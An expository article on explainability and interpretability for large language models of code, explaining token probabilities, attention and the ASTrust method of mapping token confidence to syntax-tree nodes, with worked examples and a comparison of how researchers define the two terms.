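# Explainability and Interpretability for Large Language Models of Code: Exposing Mechanisms and Mapping Predictions to Concepts

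## What a code model computes and what an explanation of it can describe

Large language models of code are neural networks trained on large collections of source code and ordinary text. Programmers use them to write and complete programs, repair bugs, generate tests and summarise existing code. A programmer who receives ten lines of Python from such a model can read, run and test them, but the lines alone don't show why the model produced a particular loop condition, or how close it came to producing another. Research on explainability and interpretability tries to answer these questions. The explanations it can give depend on what the model computes, and a small function is enough to show the main steps of that computation.

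Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, illustrated their method with a Python function named `countCharts` (the spelling is theirs). It takes a string and a character and returns the number of times the character occurs in the string. A simple version runs as follows:

```python
def countCharts(string, character):
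    count = 0
    for letter in string:
        if letter == character:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token is often only part of a word. The algorithms that build common tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and merge pieces that often occur together in a large body of text (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025, *TokDrift*). The merging does not take Python's grammar into account. In the illustration by Palacio and colleagues, the parameter list, which contains `string` and `character`, becomes seven tokens: `(`, `str`, `ing`, `,`, `char`, `acter`, `)`. A different tokenizer may cut the same text differently.

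Each token corresponds to a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. In a decoder-only model, the usual kind for generating code, the hidden state at a position carries information only from the token there and the tokens before it.

Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give it in its standard form:

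$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The model computes a query, a key and a value for every position by multiplying the current vector there by three matrices learned in training. *Q*, *K* and *V* collect the queries, keys and values for all positions, and *d_q* is the length of a query. Multiplying a query by the keys gives a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The result for a position is the weighted sum of the values. A model runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. After the model has processed `if letter ==`, one head might put most of its weight on the tokens `char` and `acter` in the parameter list. A researcher has to inspect a particular model to find out whether any of its heads does this.

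After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A second use of softmax makes probabilities of these scores:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{e^{y_{w_i}}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

*w*<sub><*i*</sub> stands for the tokens so far, *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is the score of vocabulary token *j*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose only three tokens could follow `if letter ==`: `character` with a score of 5, `string` with 3 and `count` with 1. (Many tokenizers treat a common word as a single token when a space precedes it.) The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, their sum is 171.2, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

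A separate rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here `character`. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about 12% of runs would continue with `string`. With `string`, the function would still run without an error, but it would return 0 for every string longer than one character. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation for the next position.

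### The same code as a tree

A Python interpreter cuts up the function too, but by fixed rules of grammar. It separates names, operators, keywords and punctuation, and a parser then arranges them in an abstract syntax tree (AST). The leaves of the tree are the symbols in the source code, and the nodes above them are constructs such as a loop or an if-statement. In abridged form, with the model's tokens written out for the parameter list, the tree for `countCharts` looks like this:

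```
function_definition
├── def
├── identifier              countCharts
├── parameters
│   ├── (                   (
│   ├── identifier          str   ing
│   ├── ,                   ,
│   ├── identifier          char   acter
│   └── )                   )
├── :
└── block
    ├── assignment          count = 0
    ├── for_statement       for letter in string: ...
    │   └── if_statement    if letter == character: ...
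    └── return_statement    return count
```

Two tokens fall under the `identifier` node for `string`, and all seven fall under `parameters`. The model assigns a probability to each token but not to nodes, so scoring the whole parameter list requires combining seven probabilities with an average, a median or some other rule.

Tokens also don't match nodes as neatly as the drawing suggests. Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*, state that several tokens may belong to one leaf but that one token never belongs to several leaves. Real tokenizers break this rule. In Hugging Face's course page *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*, the GPT-2 tokenizer splits the line `def add_numbers(a, b):` and returns `):` as a single token, although the parenthesis belongs to the parameter list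 and the colon to the function definition. The first line of `countCharts` ends in the same two characters. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026), a tool for inspecting code generation token by token, assigns such a token to the highest-ranked candidate node, with identifiers ranked above punctuation. This convention is workable, but it credits the token's whole probability to one construct and none to its neighbour.

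The mismatch between tokens and syntax can change a model's output. Li and colleagues tested nine models on bug fixing, code summarisation and translation between Java and Python, rewriting the input programs in ways that preserve their meaning. In one case, adding a space between a dot and the name `factorial` changed the tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to a dot and a whole `factorial`, and the model's translation changed from wrong to right. The strongest model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, changed its prediction in 6.09% of the cases where a rewrite altered the tokens. Average accuracy across the models changed little (between 2.90 points down and 0.32 up, depending on the rewrite) because gains on some programs cancel losses on others. Some of the rewrites rename variables, which changes more than where the tokens split, so the rewrites that only add spaces are cleaner evidence.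 A parser builds the same tree with or without the added space, so two inputs with identical trees can lead to different outputs. An explanation that refers only to tree nodes cannot describe what caused the difference.

### Where an explanation can get its material

An explanation of why the model wrote `character` after `==` can draw on the input, the internal states or the output probabilities. Each can be used to answer a different question and requires a different level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights, the hidden states and the ability to retrain the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*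 (2024) also treats access to log-probabilities and access to weights as separate levels, and considers black-box access the minimum for an informative audit.

An explanation based on the input identifies which parts of the prompt affected the prediction. A researcher can rename `character` to `c`, reverse the two parameters or delete the line `count = 0`, and check whether the model still predicts the right name after `==`. This requires only the model's input and output text, so it works on commercial models whose owners don't publish their internals. Model-agnostic methods, which don't depend on the design of any one model, have the same advantage. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, FeatureSHAP, for code generation and summarisation. The weakness of input-output testing is that its conclusions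 depend on which inputs researchers think to try, as Casper and colleagues stress. It can show that the parameter name mattered, but not how the model used it.

To explain how the model used the information that `character` is a parameter, a researcher has to find the layer where that information appears and the attention heads that carry it to the position after `==`. This requires the weights, or at least a service that runs arbitrary computations on them without releasing them. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) looks inside the network in this way for regions that encode the meaning of particular programming languages and for layers that hold meaning common to several. It also notes that interpretability in code models has no established ground truth, so there is little to check a finding against. Attention weights are easy to display but contested as evidence, and Esmaeili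 regards them as an incomplete proxy for how a model decides.

The output probabilities show how strongly the model favoured a token and what the alternatives were. Esmaeili calls the chosen token's probability its confidence score and derives further measures from the distribution. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the candidates, and margin confidence is the difference between the two highest probabilities. In the invented example, the margin is 0.867 minus 0.117, or 0.75. Esmaeili adds that a margin reflects local decisiveness and does not guarantee correctness. None of these measures gives the reason for the model's preference.

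Grey-box access should be enough for all of this, but commercial services provide it inconsistently. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for request settings can differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens, while requests for two or more failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These are users' tests, and the failures may reflect a fault rather than a policy. Either way, they show that a method can stop working when it relies on a company to release token probabilities. TokenScope needs attention weights as well as probabilities, and Esmaeili acknowledges that this restricts its use with closed models.

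### Kinds of explanation, and two ways to judge one

Most methods in this field are post hoc, meaning they produce an explanation after training and don't change the model's design. One example is colouring each token of `countCharts` by the probability that a trained model gave it. Atakishiyev and colleagues use the term for explanations produced after the prediction, but the example fits both definitions.

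A local explanation concerns one prediction or one snippet. The coloured `countCharts` is local, and so is any account of the single token after `==`. Atakishiyev and colleagues give a formal version, which they model on LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers:

$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The model is *f*, the prompt is *x*, and *N*<sub>*x*</sub> is a set of inputs close to the prompt. The goal is to find a simple function *g* that imitates the model on those inputs. The first term penalises disagreement between *g* and *f*, Ω penalises complexity in *g*, and λ sets the balance between them. For `countCharts`, the nearby inputs might be versions of the unfinished function with one name changed or one line missing. *g* might consist of one weight per input token, with the weights together predicting how likely the model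 is to write `character`.

Such weights are attributions, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A programmer would expect a high score for `character` in the parameter list and a score near zero for `count = 0`. One way to obtain attributions is to fit a simple imitation of the model. Other methods change the input and record the effect, follow the model's gradients back to the input, or break the computation down by layer or neuron.

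A global explanation summarises a model's behaviour over many cases. An example is the finding that a model gives lower probabilities to parameter lists than to loops across thousands of functions like `countCharts`. Researchers use the term in different ways. Palacio and colleagues (2024) compute global explanations by averaging token probabilities over a dataset, which doesn't require examining the inside of the network. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe global explanations as accounts of how the whole model works internally.

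An explanation's faithfulness is how well it describes what actually produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. If a user asks the model why it wrote `character`, it might answer that this is the value the function has to count. That explanation is plausible because any programmer would accept it, but it is faithful only if the parameter's role in the function played a part in the computation. A model that just tends to pick the last name in the parameter list would write the same line and could give the same explanation. Reversing the order of the parameters would help distinguish the two cases.

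Atakishiyev and colleagues report that a model's step-by-step explanations of its reasoning can seem convincing without being faithful. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited by Casper and colleagues, requires something close to faithfulness, namely that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output. Conversely, a complete list of the hidden states behind `character` would include everything the model computed but would not persuade anyone.

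This vocabulary does not name the methods themselves. A method can be called mechanism-exposing if it examines weights, attention or hidden states to find how a model arrives at an output, and concept-mapping if it attaches predictions, or scores derived from them, to concepts that a person already understands, such as the parameter list of `countCharts`. The literature instead uses "explainability" and "interpretability" for both kinds, and uses them inconsistently. Some researchers reserve "explainability" for the study of inner mechanisms, others reserve "interpretability" for it, and others treat the words as synonyms. Usage varies even within one research group. In 2023 Palacio and colleagues presented their tree-based scores as an explainability method and called the two words interchangeable, but in 2024 Palacio and colleagues presented a closely related method as interpretability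 and distinguished between the words. The presence of either word in a title therefore does not show whether the method examines the model's internals.

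## Explainability as mechanism, interpretability as mapping to concepts

Palacio and colleagues (2024) distinguish explainability from interpretability. They use explainability for methods that aim to find out how a language model reaches a decision "by exploring inner mechanisms or layers", and interpretability for methods that put a model's predictions in context "by associating them with an understandable concept". The paper takes its concepts from the syntax of the programming language, so a score applies to a loop or a parameter list rather than to a fragment such as `acter`. The paper's method, ASTrust, is an interpretability method in this sense.

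Palacio and colleagues present the distinction between explainability and interpretability as a stipulation. They acknowledge that the literature uses the terms inconsistently, and they separate them so that nobody mistakes the purpose of their own method. They also draw on Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's argument that users need to know why a model made a prediction as well as what it predicted. Palacio and colleagues hold that a code model is interpretable if practitioners can easily understand the reasoning behind its predictions. They conclude that a useful technique must connect some description of that reasoning with concepts that programmers already have.

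They describe the model's reasoning using its confidence in each token, which they call a proxy. That qualification matters because token probabilities can show where in a program the model was unsure but don't explain why.

### A function from the model's space to human concepts

The formal picture behind the mapping comes from research on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat the state of a model as a point in a vector space *E*<sub>*m*</sub>, whose basis vectors correspond to data such as input features and neural activations. People think in a different space, *E*<sub>*h*</sub>, whose basis vectors correspond to human concepts. An interpretation is then a function from one to the other:

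$$g : E_m \to E_h$$

Kim and colleagues add that *g* need not be perfect. It may fail to explain some aspects of the model's state, and it will never cover every human concept.

Their own version of *g* works on the inside of the network. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the dividing boundary, *v*, points in the direction of "striped" in that layer, and Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector. For each zebra picture *x* they compute

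$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of activations and *h* turns activations into the network's score for "zebra". If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Random pictures also yield a vector of this kind, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random sets, and reject any concept whose results don't differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks the method confirmed some expected links, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

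Palacio and colleagues carried the function over to code models in 2023. They write it as

$$\varphi : \vec{m} \to \vec{h}$$

The left side of the formula is the model's space, approximated by the normalised log-probabilities of its tokens, and the right side contains the nodes of the syntax tree. The ASTrust paper omits this formula but builds the same mapping from two smaller functions.

Working with image models, Kim and colleagues start from activations and express what they find in human concepts, so their method both exposes part of the mechanism and maps it to concepts. Palacio and colleagues, who study code models, start from the output instead. Two models that gave the same probabilities to the same tokens would therefore get identical explanations, however different their layers were.

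A second difference, which seems at least as important, is that the test for stripes can fail but the mapping to syntax cannot. A network may recognise zebras by something other than stripes, in which case the analyst learns from the failed test that the concept played no detectable role. In the mapping to syntax, the parser places the tokens of a parameter list under a `parameters` node because Python's grammar requires it, and that node receives a score whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to parameters. Kim and colleagues' remark that the function may be imperfect concerns what it leaves out, and does not justify assuming that the model uses the concepts the function maps to.

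### A similar line at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew much the same distinction in January 2023, eighteen months before the ASTrust paper. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In the chapter's account, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user. A third property, transparency, concerns what happened. An organisation can manage a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, at a level that suits the reader's role and skill, and a lack of interpretability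 by explaining why the system made a particular prediction. NIST is currently revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

NIST refers readers to one of its own reports, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), for the reasoning behind the two terms. The report relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once. Some are detailed and literal, and others are simple "gists" that keep only the meaning. People prefer to decide using the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction, and experts do so more than novices. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes in detail the mechanism that led to an output, regardless of context. An interpretation gives the gist in relation to the system's purpose and the user's goals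 and values.

He illustrates this with the warning light on a car's dashboard. An explanation of the light might be that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In another example, a system estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. An explanation lists the statistical model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms and shows how they combine into that probability. An interpretation for the physician is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects, and could harm other people if used needlessly.

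The three texts agree closely on explainability, which they all tie to mechanism. They agree less on interpretability than their similar wording suggests. NIST and Broniatowski relate an output to what the system is for, while Palacio and colleagues relate it to a grammar. Suppose a model completes `countCharts` with the comparison `letter == string` where it should have written `letter == character`. An interpretation in Broniatowski's sense would be that the function will probably return the wrong count and that the programmer should fix the condition before using it. ASTrust would report a confidence for the comparison and for each name in it. The programmer would have to decide what to do based on those numbers, so by Broniatowski's standard ASTrust provides only part of an interpretation.

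### Why a mapping could be a goal of its own

A programmer reviewing `countCharts` thinks about its parameters, loop and condition, not about word fragments such as `char` and `acter`. Palacio and colleagues (2024) point to the way developers document their work. For instance, a description in the numerical library NumPy begins "Convert an array", which names a data structure to say what the code does. If people understand programs in such units, an account of a model's behaviour must use them to be useful, and detail about the model's layers is not enough on its own.

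Broniatowski's report gives this argument some support from outside software engineering. He expects users who know their own field but are not machine learning experts to find detailed mechanistic explanations confusing, and to prefer simple descriptions that use familiar concepts. Most programmers who use code models fit this description. He also cites an experiment in which people saw a transparent model with only a few features. The transparency did not improve their predictions, and it may have made them worse at correcting the model's errors by giving them too much to take in. Neither point concerns code models directly, but both suggest that a correct account of the mechanism might not help a programmer decide which lines to check.

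A profiler measures where a program spends its running time, and it usually reports the time per function rather than per machine instruction. This hides the mechanism, but that is acceptable because readers want to know which function to improve. Concept-mapping methods can be useful in the same way. But the profiler's report is sound because the time spent on a function's instructions adds up to the time spent in the function. It is less clear whether the probabilities of several tokens can be combined into a meaningful measure of the model's confidence in a parameter list, and the answer depends on the arithmetic used to combine them.

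Palacio and colleagues map predictions to syntax, although programmers care more about what code does. They argue that a mapping to meaning would have to reconcile the model's confidence, the input, the predicted code and people's widely varying interpretations of it. Mistakes would be likely, and wrong explanations would undermine the trust that the method is supposed to build. Syntax is fixed, and a parser finds it automatically. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it limits what the method can explain. The comparisons `letter == string` and `letter == character` have the same tree, an operator between two identifiers, so a mapping to syntax can show that the model was less sure of one than of the other, but not what is wrong with the first.

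### How ASTrust works

ASTrust takes a snippet of code, or a large set of snippets, and produces confidence scores for syntactic constructs in four steps.

First, the tokenizer splits the code and the model assigns each token a probability. Palacio and colleagues use only these output probabilities, not attention weights or the hidden states of earlier layers.

The alignment function, δ, then assigns each token to a single leaf of the syntax tree, though several tokens may share a leaf. In the 2023 version of the method, the program matches them by position. Each node covers a known range of characters in the source text, and the program looks for the tokens within that range.

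The clustering function, θ, then works up the tree and computes a score for every node from the values beneath it. The user can choose the average, the median or the maximum for this step. The formal definition names the median:

$$\theta : \vec{\lambda} \to \mathrm{median}(\vec{n})$$

Here λ stands for the leaves and *n* for the nodes above them.

The last step groups node types into ten syntax categories. Palacio and colleagues did this grouping by hand for Python, and they don't claim that the set is complete.

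| Syntax category | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|
| Decisions | `if`, if-statements |
| Iterations | for-statements, while-statements |
| Exceptions | `try`, `raise` |
| Operators | comparisons, Boolean operators |
| Functional Programming | `lambda`, list comprehensions |
| Data Structures | dictionaries |
| Data Types | `int`, `float` |
| Testing | `assert` |
| Scope | closing brackets, return statements |
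| Natural Language | identifiers, strings, comments |

A few of these labels are easy to misread, since "Natural Language" includes every variable name and "Scope" consists largely of punctuation. The categories also cover overlapping code. A for-statement's node includes everything inside the loop, so its score in `countCharts` draws on the line `count = count + 1` and on the if-statement, which also has its own score under Decisions. A low score for a loop may therefore come from a name deep inside it, even when the model's confidence in the loop syntax itself was high.

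For a single snippet, the local explanation is the syntax tree with a score at each node, coloured from red for low values to blue for high ones. Palacio and colleagues give the example of a developer who sees low confidence at the `character` parameter and might conclude that the model may have got the parameter's type wrong.

The global explanation of a model consists of ten numbers, one per category, computed over a whole dataset. If a snippet contains no `try`, its score for that element is null rather than zero, so that missing constructs don't pull a category down. To make the numbers stable, Palacio and colleagues use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the scores and computing the same statistic on each. In their general description of the method, they use this step to estimate a mean, but in the description of the experiment and the results table they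 give bootstrapped medians, with 500 samplings.

Local and global explanations measure slightly different things. A local tree can show how confident the model was in code it wrote. For the global scores, Palacio and colleagues take existing code from GitHub and record the probability the model gave, at each position, to the token that actually comes next. In `countCharts`, the model would see everything up to `if letter ==`, and the score would depend on the probability it gave to `character`, even if it would have written something else. A global score therefore measures how well the model predicts code that people wrote. To treat it as a sign that the model's own code is right, we must also assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

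### One parameter list, several scores

Palacio and colleagues demonstrate the clustering step on the parameter list of `countCharts`. The probabilities come from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two pieces of `string` have 0.4 each and the two pieces of `character` have 0.1 each, so the five leaves receive these values:

| Leaf | `(` | `string` | `,` | `character` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
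| Probability | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper gives the `parameters` node a score of 0.23. This is the mean:

$$\frac{0.07 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1}{5} = \frac{1.17}{5} = 0.234$$

The definition, however, calls for the median. The median of the five values (0.07, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5) is 0.10, which differs from the example's result by more than a factor of two. Users can choose either setting, and a footnote states that the study used the median, so the discrepancy does not affect its results. But readers who rely on the worked example will learn a different rule from the one used for the published tables.

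The choice between mean and median matters little here, because the study treats 0.6 as the threshold for a confident prediction, and 0.23 and 0.10 are both far below it. The choice matters more when comparing constructs. Suppose the leaves of a return statement all have a probability of 0.2. By the mean, the model is more confident in the parameter list than in the return statement (0.23 against 0.20), but by the median it is less confident (0.10 against 0.20).

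A single token can also affect the mean and the median differently. If the comma's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.99, the mean would rise to 0.33 and the median would stay at 0.10. Because the median is less sensitive to extremes, it keeps one very predictable comma from inflating the score for the whole list, but it can also hide the one improbable token that the programmer should look at. In the faulty comparison `letter == string`, suppose that `letter` and `==` each had a probability of 0.95 and `string` had 0.12. The mean would be 0.67 and the median 0.95. Both are above the threshold, so the node would look safe under either rule even though it contains a bug. A developer who inspects the full tree can still find the low value at the leaf, but the global scores contain only aggregates and don't show it.

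Neither number is the probability of the parameter list. In their 2023 paper, Palacio and colleagues give the standard rule for that: the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. For the seven tokens here, the product is

$$0.07 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0000056$$

or about six in a million. A product of this kind shrinks with every token that somebody adds, so it would make long constructs look hopeless, and there are good reasons not to show it to a developer. But it makes plain what the 0.23 is. It is a summary of how predictable the pieces were, on average, at the moment each one came up. "The model is 23% sure of this parameter list" would be a natural way to read the coloured node, and it would be wrong.

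### Scores for twelve models

Palacio and colleagues applied ASTrust to twelve openly available models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion parameters. To avoid testing the models on their training data, which extended to 2021, they used changes developers made to the 200 most popular Python projects on GitHub between January 2022 and January 2023. All twelve models are now small and old. The strongest model in Li and colleagues' study of tokenizers has 32 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the largest one here. The scores are therefore not a reliable guide to where a current model is weak, but they show what the method can reveal.

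Five of the models are enough to show the pattern. GPT-Neo is a family of models trained mostly on ordinary text. The three CodeGen models in the table are the same size, and each of the later two continues training from the one before. The first was trained mostly on text, the second on code in several programming languages, and the third on Python. The last row gives the paper's overall score for each model.

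| | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 2.7B | CodeGen 2B, text | CodeGen 2B, several languages | CodeGen 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Structures | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Functional Programming | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Iterations | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Natural Language | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
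| Operators | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Data Types | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

GPT-Neo 125M, the weakest of the twelve models, scores 0.33 on Data Types, and the Python version of CodeGen 2B, the strongest, scores 0.83. On Iterations they are only 0.07 apart. A single overall score would not show that nearly all of the difference lies outside loops. This is the study's best evidence for the value of reporting scores by category. The usual measures of generated code are less informative. CodeBLEU, which compares generated code with a reference version, gives the Python version of CodeGen 2B 0.181 and CodeParrot 0.196, even though CodeParrot scores clearly lower in all ten categories.

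The cause of these differences is harder to establish. Palacio and colleagues conclude that more parameters improve the prediction of syntax, and within each family they do. But to illustrate the effect of scale, they compare the weakest and strongest models, which differ in training data as well as size. In the CodeGen series, where size is constant, the score for Data Types still rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and then to 0.83, and the score for Exceptions rises from 0.58 to 0.90. A CodeGen model with 350 million parameters and Python training also has a better overall score (0.73) than GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is nearly eight times its size. For these models, the kind of training text seems to have mattered at least as much as scale.

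The scores for Iterations are odd because the highest among the twelve models, 0.82, belongs to the CodeGen model trained mostly on text. Further training on code lowered the score, and training on Python then raised it to 0.81. Palacio and colleagues suggested in 2023 that `for` and `while` are also English words with similar meanings, so a model could learn them from prose. That may be part of the explanation, but a loop's node also includes the loop's contents, so the category doesn't isolate those two keywords. The study has no test that would distinguish this explanation from others.

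Natural Language has the lowest score, or shares it, for all twelve models. Palacio and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two explanations: the prompts contain too little context for predicting names and strings, or such text is too rare in the training data. The way they compute the global scores suggests a simpler possibility. A programmer could reasonably call a parameter `character`, `char`, `letter` or `c`, and a model that spreads its probability over all four will get a low score whichever one the programmer chose. By contrast, after an opening bracket and its contents, the grammar often leaves little choice, and the Scope category, which includes closing brackets, reaches 0.94. Part of the gap between the categories may therefore reflect how much freedom Python leaves at each point rather than what a model has failed to learn. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-Neo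 125M scores only 0.51 even on Scope.

Some sentences in the paper contradict its results table. For example, according to the text, only the Python version of CodeGen 2B passes the 0.6 threshold for Natural Language, but the multi-language version scores 0.65 in the table. According to the table, only these two of the twelve models pass the threshold in all ten categories.

### Where the definitions and their use part ways

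The ASTrust paper's classification of LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, is hard to reconcile with its own definitions. Palacio and colleagues list both under interpretability, but a few lines later they argue that such techniques are difficult to use on code models because they lack a mapping to concepts. If interpretability means mapping predictions to concepts, methods without that mapping should not be on the list. They would not fit under explainability either, since they work by changing inputs and don't explore layers.

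The gap may have opened when the group revised its definition of explainability. The 2023 version included changing a model's inputs and observing the effect, while the 2024 version keeps only the exploration of inner mechanisms. This leaves methods such as LIME without a clear category. Yet the 2024 paper calls SHAP-type attributions "explainability techniques" when it describes its human study. Broniatowski uses nearly the same definitions but classifies the methods differently, placing LIME and SHAP closer to explanation, though with reservations. In his view, LIME replaces a description of the model's inner workings with a simpler description of a different model, whose results only correlate with those of the original.

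In the other passage, which is about ASTrust itself, Palacio and colleagues write that sorting a model's performance by syntax category succeeds in "revealing the LLMs' inner workings concerning code structure". By their own definitions, explainability deals with inner workings, and ASTrust is an interpretability method. They also state elsewhere that ASTrust doesn't try to disentangle the information held in a model's layers and that it estimates how correct the predicted elements are. They support the claim about inner workings with a causal analysis that relates the scores to the model's prediction error, but that analysis too uses only the model's outputs and properties of the code.

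On a charitable reading, "inner workings" here means regularities in behaviour that an overall score conceals, and the study does find some. The probability of `finally`, the keyword that introduces clean-up code after a `try`, differs by 0.90 between the weakest and the strongest model, which nobody would have guessed from their overall scores of 0.48 and 0.84. But this difference only describes what the two models predict. Learning what the stronger model has in its layers that the weaker one lacks would require examining those layers, which Palacio and colleagues call explainability.

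## Interpretability as inspection of the model, explainability as an account from outside

Many researchers would call examining a model's layers "interpretability" and reserve "explainability" for methods that account for a model's output from outside. Vitale and colleagues make this distinction in their paper on FeatureSHAP, the method for code models that uses only input and output text. In their terms, interpretable methods let people inspect a model or its features directly, while explainable methods are post hoc and need no access to its internals. Denys Poshyvanyk is an author of both this paper and the ASTrust paper, so the two usages don't belong to separate groups of researchers.

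The usage is older than code models and grew out of a debate about which machine learning models people can understand and what they can learn about the others.

### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that many papers claimed interpretability for their models without agreeing on what the word meant. He sorted the ideas behind it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers what else people can learn from a model after training.

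In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take its input and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A reader can do this with the function `countCharts`, running it by hand on "banana" and "a" to get 3, but not with a code model that has 1.3 billion parameters. Lipton also describes weaker kinds of transparency, in which each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, as the nodes of a decision tree often do, or the training procedure is understood well enough to guarantee its result. He doesn't limit transparency to particular types of model, because a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

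Post hoc explanations include written reasons, visualisations, maps of the parts of an input that mattered, and examples from the data that are similar to the input. They can be useful without showing how a model works, and they don't require a less accurate model. Lipton compares them with the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may come from a different process than the decisions themselves. He also warns that optimising explanations to satisfy users may produce misleading but plausible ones.

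Lipton called both groups interpretability but said the division between them is not absolute. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) describes other writers who limit the term to how well a model's internal operations can be understood. They argue that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the difference determines which models people should use. She defines an interpretable model as one whose designers constrained its form from the start so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject, though she accepts that no single definition fits every field. Explainable machine learning, by contrast, builds a second model to imitate a black box, which may be a function that is too complicated for anyone to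 understand or that a company keeps secret.

"Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes. If a second model built to explain a black box always made the same predictions as the black box, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must differ from the original somewhere. Even a second model that makes nearly the same predictions may rely on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

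Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong as a general rule. It applies to explanations that use a second model to imitate the first, as in LIME. But if someone deletes a sentence from a prompt and the code model writes exactly the same function, the report that the deletion changed nothing is true for that prompt, even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations. For example, a map of where an image classifier found its evidence can look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and it doesn't show what the classifier did with that part of the picture. She suggests calling many such results summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

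Rudin instead recommends using an interpretable model from the start. Her evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, a list of three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. But no short list of rules can write Python functions, so this advice is little help to users of code models, though her warning about imitations still applies.

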